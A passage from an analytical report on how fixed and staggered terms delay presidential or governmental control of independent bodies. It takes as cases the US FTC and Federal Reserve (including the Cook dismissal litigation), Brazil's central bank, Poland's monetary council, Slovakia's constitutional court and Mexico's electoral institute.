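Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Presidents now control the commissions' broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, which Congress may have granted because it believed that presidents would not control them.

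The ruling directly covers only the FTC. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) reports that the Court set the Federal Reserve apart because of its history and, on the same day, allowed a Fed governor to stay in office while she fights her dismissal. Exceptions for other commissions are less likely. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts's examples of possible exceptions did not include agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination at work. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

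### When a term is only a maximum

Once a president can dismiss members at will, fixed terms guarantee no delay, and doubling the FTC's terms to fourteen years would not change that. Fixed terms remain lawful, but they now only limit how long a member may serve.

Party caps also lose most of their effect, because they set a maximum for each party but no minimum. Trump still may not appoint a fourth Republican to the FTC, but he can dismiss the Democrats and leave their seats empty. On the day of the ruling, the commission had two Republicans and three vacancies. Presidents used to fill the opposition's seats largely by custom, and the Senate often confirmed nominees in pairs, one from each party. According to Partnership for Public Service figures published before the ruling, the Senate had confirmed twelve new Republicans and no Democrats to commissions with party caps since Trump's return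 to office. Nine of these 23 commissions had no opposition members left.

By the same count, Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss 20 members with removal protection, at 12 of the 17 full-time bodies that had it. Dismissals can change control of a commission within months. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which orders recalls of dangerous goods, has five seats with seven-year terms, and Democrats held three of them when Trump returned to office. He dismissed all three in May 2025, about four months later. One of the two Republicans later resigned, leaving the acting chair, Peter Feldman, to exercise the commission's powers alone.

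Custom had protected some members even where no statute did. Gorsuch notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has never had a formal for-cause rule, but presidents and courts generally treated its members as if they were protected by one. The SEC was also among the nine commissions without an opposition member. If a president nominates nobody to the minority's seats, they will eventually become empty without any dismissals.

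Quorum rules can still constrain a president, but they often harm other people. For several months, dismissals left the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, with too few members to decide cases, so workers with claims before the boards had to wait.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum at more commissions, or a supermajority for their decisions. On a commission split three to two, requiring four votes would let the minority block decisions. The rule would have to count all five seats, including vacant ones, or a president could dismiss the two opponents and let the other three decide unanimously. Even then, a president who wanted the commission to do nothing could dismiss the two opponents, leaving too few members to cast four votes. Such a law would also need the president's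 signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

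## The United States Federal Reserve: fourteen-year terms under pressure

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended removal protection at the FTC but upheld it for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, which should make a new president wait at least six years to appoint a majority of the board. But most governors leave long before their terms end, so presidents from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden had a majority after about three and a half years on average. Donald Trump began his second term with two of his earlier appointees on the board, and in early December 2026 he was still one short of a majority.

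### Seven governors, twelve votes on interest rates

The president nominates the seven governors and the Senate confirms them. One fourteen-year term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026), a governor may serve only one full term, the president may dismiss governors only for cause, and no rule limits how many may come from one party. A governor whose term has expired may stay until a successor takes office.

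When a Fed governor leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of the term, as at most US financial regulators. The ban on reappointment does not cover these replacements, so the president may then give them a full term. They therefore have the same reason to please the president as anyone on a renewable term. Lisa Cook joined in 2022 to finish a term with less than two years left, and Biden had to nominate her again before she got a term that runs to 2038.

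The chair is a governor who serves a separate four-year term as chair, which also needs Senate approval. A chair whom the president does not reappoint can therefore stay on the board as an ordinary member.

A committee of twelve sets interest rates. Its members are the seven governors and five of the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own. Four governors are a majority of the board but have only a third of the committee's votes, so controlling the board is not enough to control interest rates. A US president who relied on governors alone would need all seven.

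The board also offers an indirect route to capture because it approves the regional presidents, whose five-year terms all end at once, an extreme case of bunching. When the last set of terms ended in February 2026, a board majority could have rejected all twelve. *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move* (Ma, 2025) reports that the board reappointed eleven of them two months early, leaving out only Atlanta's, who was stepping down. The next set of terms ends in 2031. The vote was unanimous, so Trump's three appointees at the time helped close off the route, which shows that appointees do not always side with whoever appointed them.

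### How the terms reached fourteen years

*Should the Composition of the Board of Governors be Changed* (Hackley, 1970) traces the terms through the congressional record. The original board of 1913 also had seven members, but two were administration officials, the Treasury secretary and the comptroller of the currency. The other five served staggered ten-year terms. A new president therefore started with two votes and needed two vacancies for a majority, which guaranteed a two-year delay. Both bills from the Senate's banking committee aimed to stop a new president from choosing a majority within two years.

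Congress raised the number of appointed members to six in 1922 and lengthened their terms to twelve years in 1933. The Banking Act of 1935 removed the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller of the Currency from the board, added a seventh appointed member and lengthened terms to fourteen years. By the formula used for other bodies, the guaranteed delay rose to four years in 1933 and six in 1935.

Congress more likely chose fourteen-year terms so that one of the board's seven terms would end every two years than to protect the board's independence. Later accounts give independence as the reason, but Hackley found no clear sign of that, and only one member of Congress, Senator Elmer Thomas, seems to have commented on the change at all.

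The Treasury secretary was removed from the board with the declared aim of making it more independent. Senator Carter Glass, a former Treasury secretary, told colleagues that he had attended no more than one or two of the board's meetings but had still dominated it. Removing officials from the board also added slightly more to the delay than lengthening the terms did. Seven governors on twelve-year terms would have guaranteed a delay of 5.1 years, so the change in membership accounts for 1.1 of the two years that the 1935 law added.

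### Six years on paper, three and a half in practice

Governors who joined after the 1936 reorganisation have served 6.8 years on average, and half have served 5.2 years or less, according to the Congressional Research Service. William McChesney Martin, who chaired the board from 1951 to 1970, was the first to complete a full fourteen-year term. He told Congress in 1952 that fourteen years was "much longer than is necessary or desirable".

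The dates in the Federal Reserve's *Board of Governors Members, 1914-Present* show when each president first had four sitting governors he had appointed or reappointed.

| President | Took office | Fourth appointee sitting | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | January 1981 | February 1986 | 5.0 |
| George H. W. Bush | January 1989 | December 1991 | 2.9 |
| Bill Clinton | January 1993 | November 1997 | 4.8 |
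| George W. Bush | January 2001 | August 2002 | 1.5 |
| Barack Obama | January 2009 | May 2012 | 3.3 |
| Donald Trump (first term) | January 2017 | December 2020 | 3.9 |
| Joe Biden | January 2021 | September 2023 | 2.6 |

None of the seven presidents waited six years for a majority on the Federal Reserve Board. Five had one within a single term, although Trump's came only a month before he left office.

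Early resignations account for the difference. Governors stay for 6.8 years on average, so a seat opens about once a year instead of every two years, and the fourth should open 2.9 to 3.9 years into a presidency. The actual average is 3.5 years.

How quickly a president fills seats depends on luck and on the Senate. George W. Bush was the quickest partly because he inherited two seats that had been empty since 1998 and 1999. Clinton had three appointees on the board by mid-1996, but one of them, Janet Yellen, resigned the following February, and he didn't have four until that November. A president can therefore lose a seat through an early departure as well as gain one, but over a whole presidency early departures usually speed up the process.

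Some economists concluded long ago that a fourteen-year term was unrealistic and proposed terms of between five and ten years. Hackley notes that one critic of the fourteen-year term still objected to five years, because governors would worry about their next job. Most governors leave early because little depends on their staying, but when a president is trying to gain control of the board, a long term lets those with years left put off leaving.

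### Seat by seat, 2025 and 2026

Two of Trump's earlier appointees, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, had long terms still to run, so he needed only two more seats for a majority. Under the schedule, one would open in January 2026 and the next in January 2028, three years after he returned to office.

| Term ends | Governor in January 2025 | Appointed by | What happened | Governor in December 2026 |
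|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, then January 2040 | Adriana Kugler | Biden | Resigned in August 2025; Stephen Miran served from September 2025 to May 2026 | Kevin Warsh (Trump) |
| January 2028 | Jerome Powell | Obama | Stopped being chair in May 2026 and stayed as a governor | Powell |
| January 2030 | Christopher Waller | Trump | No change | Waller |
| January 2032 | Michael Barr | Biden | Gave up a vice-chair post in February 2025 and stayed as a governor | Barr |
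| January 2034 | Michelle Bowman | Trump | Took over Barr's vice-chair post in June 2025 | Bowman |
| January 2036 | Philip Jefferson | Biden | No change; vice chair until September 2027 | Jefferson |
| January 2038 | Lisa Cook | Biden | Trump tried to dismiss her in August 2025; courts kept her in office | Cook |

Kugler's resignation on 8 August 2025 gave Trump his third appointee, but it brought the vacancy forward by less than six months. Miran took the seat 39 days later while on leave as head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Before joining the administration, he had argued that presidents should be able to dismiss governors at will. His term ended in January 2026, and he stayed as a holdover until 21 May.

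Warsh, who had been a governor from 2006 to 2011, replaced Miran the next day and became chair. Because Miran was also a Trump appointee, the number of Trump appointees on the board stayed at three. It would have risen to four if Powell had left the board, as outgoing chairs normally do, but he stayed on as a governor, and his term runs until January 2028. The last former chair to stay for more than a few weeks was Marriner Eccles, who lost the post in 1948 and left the board in 1951. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board*, points out that few explicit rules govern how the board runs itself, so Powell's presence could lead to a power struggle with Warsh.

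### What *Trump v. Cook* decided

On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance regulator published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her main residence at the same time to get better loan terms. Cook denies the allegation. Trump called for her resignation on social media within half an hour, and five days later he sent her a dismissal letter. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

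Cook sued, and on 9 September a district court ordered that she remain in office during the case. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) five of the nine justices refused. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices joined.

The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Roberts held that courts may review the decision, because otherwise governors would have hardly more protection than officials whom the president can dismiss at will. The government also argued that "cause" covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook argued that it covered only poor performance in office or having been ineligible for the post in the first place. The majority rejected both definitions and required a "substantial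 threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A court has to ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or whether the president just wants someone "more congenial".

Cook won on the narrower ground that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection has a right to hear the charges and answer them before dismissal. The president must explain the evidence, offer a way to respond and set a deadline, although an exchange of documents is enough. A social media post demanding her resignation met none of these requirements.

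The majority held that a court can keep a governor in office while her case continues if her claim is likely to succeed. This part of the ruling matters most for the length of the delay. Cook has kept her job during her case, while Slaughter was out of her job at the FTC for most of hers.

The Court did not decide whether Trump has good cause to dismiss Cook. Nobody had yet established the facts, and the mortgage documents were not in the record. The Court also left open whether conduct before taking office can justify dismissal. The district court had said it cannot, but the majority did not adopt that limit. The majority added in a footnote that the order does not stop the president from "trying again".

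### Why the central bank was different

Roberts relied on the history of two earlier national banks. The first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, a later one chartered the Second Bank in 1816, and both had a good deal of independence from the government. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage a national bank's credit. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks and concluded that the Constitution allows Congress to keep presidents from controlling monetary policy. The majority also noted that the Federal Reserve is unusual in that it sets its own budget and its regional banks are privately owned.

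The historical comparison is weaker than the opinion suggests. At the Second Bank, private shareholders chose 20 of the 25 directors, and the president could dismiss the five he appointed. The bank's independence came from its private directors, whereas the president appoints every governor of the Federal Reserve. Roberts answers that the principle matters more than the details. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling of the same day and thought the question deserved more than a few paragraphs.

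Practical worries probably also played a part. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the central bank's status could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. The government had not disputed that the governors' protection was constitutional.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted by News From The States, called the decision "cold comfort" because it rested on one vote and on procedure. That is fair about Cook's own job, but the board's position is somewhat safer than the vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the governors' protection was unconstitutional. The other three objected mainly that the Court was deciding too much too early, so their views on the constitutional question are unknown.

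The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the central bank as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officials at will. It suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era when other officials claim protection, and few modern agencies could cite one. Congress may not be able to avoid this problem by giving new tasks to the Federal Reserve because, according to a footnote, the ruling does not cover regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

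### The second attempt and the new Senate

After the ruling, Trump promised "appropriate action immediately" (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The action came just over three months later, in an October memo that set up a White House committee and instructed Cook to appear before it on 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026).

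The White House later moved the hearing to 14 December. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer objected to Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, sitting on the committee and asked for time to study the evidence. Through her lawyers, Cook called the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If Trump dismisses her again after the hearing, the courts will have to decide whether the committee gave her a real chance to respond and may also have to settle what "cause" means.

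The Democrats won control of the Senate in the November election. A Democratic majority will probably reject any nominee it considers too close to the administration, according to Irwin's *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, who has called Warsh a "sock puppet" of the administration, is due to chair the committee that handles nominations. Only one Democratic senator voted to confirm Warsh. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* (2026) describes a Democratic majority as the broadest check so far on Trump's efforts to control the central bank.

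The check begins on 3 January 2027, when the new Senate first meets. If a seat opened immediately after Cook's hearing, the outgoing Republican majority would have less than three weeks to fill it. Miran's appointment was fast, and it still took almost six weeks after Kugler left.

The election result could also encourage departures. Irwin suggests that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may feel freer to go if they trust the Senate to block unsuitable successors. But a blocked nomination leaves the seat empty, which would help Trump's side. If one of the four governors appointed by Democratic presidents left, the board would be split three to three. If two left, Trump's three appointees would be a majority of the remaining five, without the Senate confirming anyone.

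### What has kept the fourth seat from Trump

The effects of the terms, the governors' decisions, the courts and the Senate depend on one another, so they cannot be added up. Each estimate below changes one of these factors and shows when Trump would have had his fourth appointee, assuming that each additional vacancy takes as long to fill as Kugler's did.

| Change | Fourth appointee joins | Months after January 2025 |
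|---|---|---|
| Barr leaves the board when he gives up his vice-chair post | September 2025 | 8 |
| The courts let Cook's dismissal take effect | October 2025 | 8 |
| Powell leaves when he stops being chair | About July 2026 | 17 |
| All four governors stay to the end of their terms, and the Senate confirms a successor to Powell | February 2028 | 36 |
| The same, but the new Senate confirms nobody | Not before Trump leaves office in January 2029 | 48 or more |

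The terms alone would delay political capture of the board for 36 months from Trump's return to office. This delay is half the six years usually quoted because he already had two appointees on the board. By early December 2026, the board had resisted capture for a little over 22 of those months.

Barr's decision and the court order have each been essential to the delay for about 14 months. If either had gone the other way, Trump would have had his majority in the autumn of 2025. Powell's decision has mattered for about five months. The new Senate has not added to the delay yet, but it is the only one of these causes that could extend it beyond the 36 months that the terms provide.

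The courts can protect Cook from dismissal, but any governor is free to resign. Powell, Barr or Jefferson could have given Trump a majority on the Board at almost any time since September 2025 by leaving for another job, as most governors in their position have done.

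## Spread and bunched terms: Brazil's central bank, Poland's monetary council and Slovakia's court

Directors of Brazil's central bank serve four years, compared with fourteen for US Federal Reserve governors. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva still had to wait two years to appoint a majority of the bank's board, because a 2021 law spreads its vacancies across each presidency. Members of Poland's Monetary Policy Council serve six years, but almost all their terms ended in early 2016, and PiS had a majority on the council about three months after taking office. Slovakia's constitutional judges serve twelve years, and nine of the thirteen left on the same day in February 2019.

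### Brazil ties terms to the presidential calendar

Lula's predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, signed Complementary Law 179 on 24 February 2021. The law, reproduced in Congresso em Foco's *Bolsonaro sanciona autonomia do Banco Central com vetos* (2021), gives the central bank a governor and eight directors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. These nine people also set Brazil's main interest rate, the Selic, as a committee called Copom.

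At Brazil's central bank, two directors start their terms on 1 March of a president's first year, and two more on 1 January of the second. The governor and another two directors start on 1 January of the third year, and the last two on 1 January of the fourth. A new president can therefore fill two of the nine seats in the first year, four by the start of the second and seven, a majority, by the start of the third.

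If nine four-year terms were evenly spaced, a new government would wait between 1.8 and 2.2 years to appoint a majority, depending on when it took office. Brazil's law removes this variation by making each term exactly as long as a presidency, so the same seats open at the same point under every president.

The law also covers several other ways schedules break down. A replacement for a member who leaves early serves only the rest of that term, and if an appointment is late, the outgoing member stays until the successor takes office. The president can dismiss members only for incapacitating illness, certain court convictions or proven and repeated poor performance, and dismissal for poor performance also needs an absolute majority of the Senate. Members may be reappointed once, which is the law's weak point.

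The law gave the first board members terms of unequal length, from ten months to almost four years, to start the rotation. Bolsonaro appointed the sitting governor, Roberto Campos Neto, to one of the longest terms, which ran until 31 December 2024, as Congresso em Foco reported at the time.

### Seat by seat under Lula

Lula took office on 1 January 2023. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news site, described him as the first president to govern with a nine-member rate-setting committee that included none of his appointees. The appointment dates in the table come from the Senate's official list, *Banco Central do Brasil* (Senado Federal, 2026).

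| Terms ended | Seats | Successors appointed | Lula's appointees on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | 2 | 7 July 2023 | 2 of 9 |
| 31 December 2023 | 2 | 27 December 2023 | 4 of 9 |
| 31 December 2024 | 3, including the governor's | 31 December 2024 | 7 of 9 |
| 31 December 2025 | 2 | Nobody by late November 2026 | 7 of 7 |

Lula's appointees gained a majority on the central bank's board in January 2025, as soon as the law allowed. He had filled the first two seats four months late, but this did not delay the majority. The new governor was Gabriel Galípolo, a former deputy finance minister whom Lula had put on the board in 2023. His promotion created an unscheduled vacancy for a director, which Lula filled on the same day.

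No member appointed before Lula took office gave him a seat to fill by leaving early. At the Federal Reserve, early departures cut a six-year delay to about three and a half years. A four-year term is short enough for most people to finish, so the actual delay is closer to the one on paper.

The Senate's list also shows how quickly presidents since 2003 appointed five members after succeeding a president from a different party. Before the 2021 law, the bank's leaders had no fixed terms.

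| President | Took office | Fifth appointee joined | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lula, first term | January 2003 | May 2003 | 4 |
| Michel Temer | May 2016 | July 2016 | 2 |
| Jair Bolsonaro | January 2019 | November 2019 | 11 |
| Lula, third term | January 2023 | January 2025 | 24 |

Lula's wait under the 2021 law was more than twice as long as any other in the table. The table omits Dilma Rousseff, who succeeded Lula in 2011, because she came from the same party and kept most of his directors. She appointed her fifth member only in April 2015, more than four years after taking office, although no law made her wait. The comparison shows that four-year terms can produce a substantial delay, but not how much fixed terms, removal protection and spacing each contributed, because the 2021 law introduced all three at once.

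### The quarrel with Campos Neto

The delay was uncomfortable for both sides. The Selic stood at 13.75% when Lula returned to office, and he publicly attacked Campos Neto for keeping it there. Some of the hostility was personal. According to Reuters' *Analysis-Lula's embrace of new Brazil central banker has markets wary* (2024), Campos Neto had voted in the 2022 election in a football shirt favoured by Bolsonaro's supporters. In June 2024 he attended a dinner that the governor of São Paulo, a possible challenger to Lula, gave in his honour. Campos Neto maintained that central bankers could be close to politicians and still be independent.

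Lula's appointees affected a decision long before they were a majority. Banco Central do Brasil's *Ata da Reunião do Comitê de Política Monetária* (2023) records the first meeting that two of them attended, in August 2023. The committee voted 5 to 4 to cut the rate by half a percentage point instead of a quarter. Lula's two appointees voted for the larger cut, along with Campos Neto and two other existing members. Because the seven existing members were split 4 to 3 in favour of the smaller cut, two new votes were enough to change the result, as the median-voter argument predicts.

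In May 2024 the committee split according to who had appointed each member. The bank's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2024) show that Campos Neto and the four other members appointed before Lula's presidency voted to cut the rate by a quarter of a point, to 10.5%. All four of Lula's appointees voted for half a point. If members' views were unrelated to who appointed them, a 5 to 4 vote would split this way about once in 126 times.

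The two camps were closer than the vote count suggests, since everyone agreed that policy had to remain tight. Those who wanted the larger cut argued that the committee had announced one in March and would lose credibility by abandoning it, while the majority thought that rising inflation forecasts justified a change. Outside the committee, Gleisi Hoffmann, the head of Lula's Workers' Party, called the decision a "crime against the country" and blamed the bank's autonomy for it, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's central bank cuts Selic rate by 0.25 to 10.5* (2024).

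The delay therefore made a difference of a quarter of a percentage point at that meeting. The committee's next five decisions were unanimous, and by December 2024 it was raising rates by a full point at a time.

### What Lula's majority did

Investors worried that Galípolo would be too obliging to Lula, who had called him a "golden boy" and taken him to meetings with foreign heads of state. But at its first meeting with a Lula-appointed majority, in January 2025, the committee voted unanimously to raise the interest rate by one percentage point to 13.25%, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2025).

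That vote proves little, because the committee had announced the increase in December, while Campos Neto was still governor. Alexandre Schwartsman, a former director whom Lula appointed in 2003, told Reuters that the real test would come after March, when the announced increases ran out. The committee passed that test by continuing to raise the rate, to 15% in June 2025, and keeping it there into 2026. In November 2026 the rate was 13.75%, the same as when Lula took office, and his party was still demanding lower rates, according to The Rio Times' *Lula's Party Wants More Posts, Lower Rates* (2026).

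Lula has had enough appointees on the monetary policy committee to control it since January 2025, but its decisions give little sign that its members follow his wishes. The Senate may have helped protect the committee's independence, since it must also approve nominees. A Senate committee approved Galípolo unanimously, and opposition members praised his qualifications.

### Two empty seats and a new bill

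The last two members from before Lula's presidency, Diogo Guillen and Renato Gomes, reached the end of their terms in December 2025. They could have stayed until successors arrived, but Ayres reported for Reuters that they were expected to leave, and they did. Until then, Copom had never made a decision with two empty seats in the available records, which begin in 1998.

Lula was in no hurry to fill the vacant seats. In March 2026 Ayres, Paraguassu and Caram reported tension between the government and Senate leaders, a police investigation into a failed bank that made confirmation hearings unlikely, and investors' resistance to the finance minister's suggested candidates. They noted that if the seats stayed empty all year, the winner of the October election would fill them.

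A fixed schedule protects a board only if someone fills the seats on time. If Lula had lost that election, his inaction would have had the opposite effect of a midnight appointment, leaving seats for his successor to fill. The successor would have started with two open seats, gained two more in March 2027 and reached six in January 2028. The delay before a majority would have fallen from two years to one, without any change in the law.

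Lula won, so he kept the right to nominate directors for the two empty seats. Amantéa (2026), in *Lula indicará seis diretores ao Banco Central até 2027 para mudar juros*, counts six seats for him to fill by the end of 2027: those two, two whose terms end in February and two whose terms end in December. In late November the government was preparing names for the empty seats, according to Pupo (2026), in *Governo deveria acelerar pauta econômica com Congresso mais favorável*. Correio do Povo's *Senado vê tempo hábil para votar indicações ao BC* reports that the government was giving priority to a Supreme Court seat, although its allies feared that the more right-wing Congress due in February would be harder to persuade.

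A Workers' Party bill, number 65/2026, is a larger threat to the schedule. Imirante's *PT define projeto de mudanças no Banco Central como prioridade para Lula* (2026) reports that the party has made the bill a priority. Amantéa explains that it would attach the bank to the finance ministry, while nominally preserving its technical autonomy, and start the governor's term in a president's first year instead of the third. Supporters say the bank needs more democratic control and should not work against an elected government's economic policy.

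Moving the governor's term to start in the president's first year would halve the delay. If the directors' dates stayed the same, a new president would fill three seats in the first year and reach five on 1 January of the second. On that calendar, Lula would have had five appointees by January 2024. If his governor had voted with the other four that May, the committee would have made the larger cut.

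### Poland's monetary council, January to June 2016

Poland's Monetary Policy Council sets the country's interest rates. Under Article 227 of the constitution, it consists of the president of the central bank and nine members with six-year terms. The president of Poland, the Sejm and the Senate each choose three of the nine. The council decides by majority, and the central bank's president breaks ties.

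The first nine members of Poland's monetary council took office together in early 1998, and the constitution did not stagger their successors' terms. Most seats therefore came up again in early 2004, 2010 and 2016, the last time just after PiS formed its government on 16 November 2015. If the council's ten six-year terms had been evenly spaced, a new government would have had to wait at least three years to fill six seats.

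| When in 2016 | New members | Chosen by | Appointees of the new majority, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | 3 | Senate | 3 |
| Early February | 2 | Sejm | 5 |
| 20 February | 2 | President Duda | 7 |
| Late March | 1 | Sejm | 8 |
| June | 1, the central bank's president | Sejm, on Duda's proposal | 9 |

The number of seats on the monetary council held by PiS appointees passed six on 20 February, 96 days after the party took office. PiS broke rules in its takeover of the Constitutional Tribunal, but it did not break any here and did not need to. By June, Jerzy Osiatyński was the only member left from before PiS took office. He had joined in December 2013 after another member resigned, and the law gave him a full six-year term rather than the remainder of his predecessor's. His term therefore ran until December 2019, which kept the new government from filling the seat when it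 filled the others.

Poland's constitution divides the appointments among the president, the Sejm and the Senate to keep one party from controlling the council. This works when no single party holds all three. In 2010 Civic Platform controlled both houses of parliament, but President Lech Kaczyński, whom PiS had backed, chose three members. In 2022 PiS held the Sejm and the presidency, but the opposition had a narrow majority in the Senate and chose three members. In 2016 PiS held all three institutions, so the division made no difference.

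Poles elect the Sejm and the Senate on the same day, and in 2015 they had chosen a president only five months earlier. Dividing appointments among three bodies is a safeguard only if one swing in public opinion is unlikely to give the same party control of all three, and holding the elections close together makes that outcome likely.

Staggered terms would have delayed PiS's control of the council even though the party held all three appointing institutions. Suppose the Senate's three seats had opened in early 2016, the Sejm's in early 2018 and the president's in early 2020. Counting the central bank's president, PiS would have had four appointees by June 2016 and seven in early 2018. With the same six-year terms, it would have taken control after 27 months instead of three.

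Bunching does not always favour a new government. The Sejm elected in 2019 waited more than two years for the next round of vacancies, in 2022. When Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, no seat chosen by parliament was due to open before January 2028, after the next election. The winners of that election can expect most of the council's seats to open within about their first year. A government may therefore fill most of the council almost immediately or never get the chance, regardless of the size of its mandate.

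As in Brazil, the new majority did not cut rates right away. The council kept its main rate at 1.5%, the level it inherited, until the pandemic reached Poland in March 2020.

### Nine Slovak judges leave on one day

Slovakia's Constitutional Court has thirteen judges, who serve a single twelve-year term. For each vacancy, parliament elects two candidates and the president appoints one of them. If the terms were evenly spaced, a new government would wait at least five and a half years for seven seats to open.

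Slovakia's terms were bunched for the same reason as Poland's. The court's first judges took office in 1993, and most of their successors joined in groups, including nine in February 2007 whose terms all ended on 16 February 2019. Parliament therefore had to elect eighteen candidates, and whoever controlled the selection would shape the court until 2031.

The high stakes made agreement harder. Robert Fico, a former prime minister who led Smer, the largest governing party, applied for a seat on the court and later withdrew. Deputies quarrelled over whether to vote in secret and elected nobody in the February ballots. President Andrej Kiska, an opponent of Fico, had already left up to three seats empty between 2014 and 2017 because he considered parliament's candidates unsuitable.

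After the nine judges left, the court had four members. The full court needed seven votes to make a decision, so it could not rule on whether laws were constitutional, although a panel of three could still hear some individual complaints. In early April parliament elected eight candidates, and Kiska appointed three of them later that month. That brought the court to seven judges, so it could strike down a law only if all of them agreed. Kiska's successor, Zuzana Čaputová, appointed the last six on 10 October, almost eight months after the seats had opened.

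Neither side captured the court, because Smer and its partners controlled the list of candidates while presidents from outside their camp chose from it. Poland's monetary council lacked this division of power in 2016. The division also left the court barely functioning for months. If one party had held both parliament and the presidency, it could have replaced more than two thirds of the judges at once, despite their twelve-year terms.

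Slovakia amended its constitution in December 2020, effective January 2021. If parliament does not elect enough candidates in time, the president may now choose from those it has elected, even if there are fewer than two for each seat. This would have let Kiska fill eight seats from the eight names he had in April 2019, but it would not have helped in February, when he had none. The change also gives parliament a reason to elect its full quota, since the president can otherwise fill seats from a short list.

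The amendment makes a deadlock less damaging, but the terms of the judges appointed in 2019 still end close together, three in April 2031 and six that October. If parliaments serve their full four years from now on, the October vacancies will coincide with a general election, and the outgoing and incoming parliaments may argue over which of them chooses the candidates, as in Poland in 2015. Slovakia could spread out later vacancies by appointing the judges of 2031 for terms of different lengths, as Brazil did with its first board in 2021.

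### Four years against six and twelve

| Body | Term | How the seats opened | Delay with even spacing | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's central bank | 4 years | Two or three at a time, between 2023 and 2026 | 1.8 to 2.2 years | 24 months |
| Poland's Monetary Policy Council | 6 years | Eight of ten in about two months | 3 to 3.6 years | 3 months |
| Slovakia's Constitutional Court | 12 years | Nine of thirteen on one day | 5.5 to 6.5 years | No capture; two camps shared the appointments |

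Brazil's terms were a third shorter than Poland's but delayed capture by a new government more than seven times as long. The Polish calculation above is better evidence for spacing than this comparison, because it changes only the dates and keeps the country, party and term length the same. Slovakia's case shows that most of a court's seats can come open on a single day even with twelve-year terms, but it is harder to use because the outcome depended on who held the presidency.

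The date of the fifth vacancy protects Brazil's central bank from a newly elected president, and the law could have fixed that date without staggering the nine terms. If all nine ended together on 1 January of a president's third year, a new president would also wait two years for a majority.

But governments do not always change on schedule. Temer became acting president in May 2016, in the second year of Rousseff's second term, when the Senate suspended her during her impeachment. Under the present calendar, someone taking over then would fill three seats the following January and reach five, a majority, a year later, almost twenty months after taking office. If all nine terms ended together that first January, the same person would fill the whole board in less than eight months. With Brazil's spacing, a new president needs at least about a year to gain a majority through scheduled vacancies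 alone, whenever they take power.

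## Election commissions in Mexico and the Philippines

Election commissioners in Mexico and the Philippines serve staggered fixed terms that end in groups. In Mexico, a new commissioner needs the votes of two thirds of the deputies present, and a lottery decides if no candidate gets them. Commissioners chosen since Morena, the governing left-wing party, won the 2018 election became a majority in April 2023, when the schedule of terms allowed, but Morena and its allies had not chosen any of them alone. In the Philippines, the president appoints the commissioners, and the Supreme Court has defended the staggering of their terms since 1955. However, the terms are so short that every president who serves a full six years fills a majority of the seats through scheduled vacancies, and often all of them.

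### Eleven councillors in three groups

The General Council of Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) has eleven voting members, a president and ten councillors. It organises federal elections, checks campaign spending and allocates the proportional seats in Congress. Under Article 41 of the constitution, reproduced in Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2026), members serve nine years and cannot be re-elected.

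The Chamber of Deputies appointed the first eleven councillors on 3 April 2014, according to INE's *Acuerdo del Consejo General del Instituto Nacional Electoral* (2023). It gave them terms of different lengths to start the rotation. Under the transitional rule in INE (2014), three councillors received three-year terms, four received six-year terms, and the other three and the president received nine-year terms.

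| Group took office | Seats | How the Chamber chose them | Terms end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 11 | Cross-party vote | 2017 (3), 2020 (4), 2023 (4) |
| April 2017 | 3: Dania Ravel, Jaime Rivera, Claudia Zavala | Cross-party vote | April 2026 |
| July 2020 | 4: Norma de la Cruz, Uuc-kib Espadas, Martín Faz, Carla Humphrey | Cross-party vote | July 2029 |
| April 2023 | 4: Guadalupe Taddei (president), Jorge Montaño, Rita Bell López, Arturo Castillo | Lottery | April 2032 |
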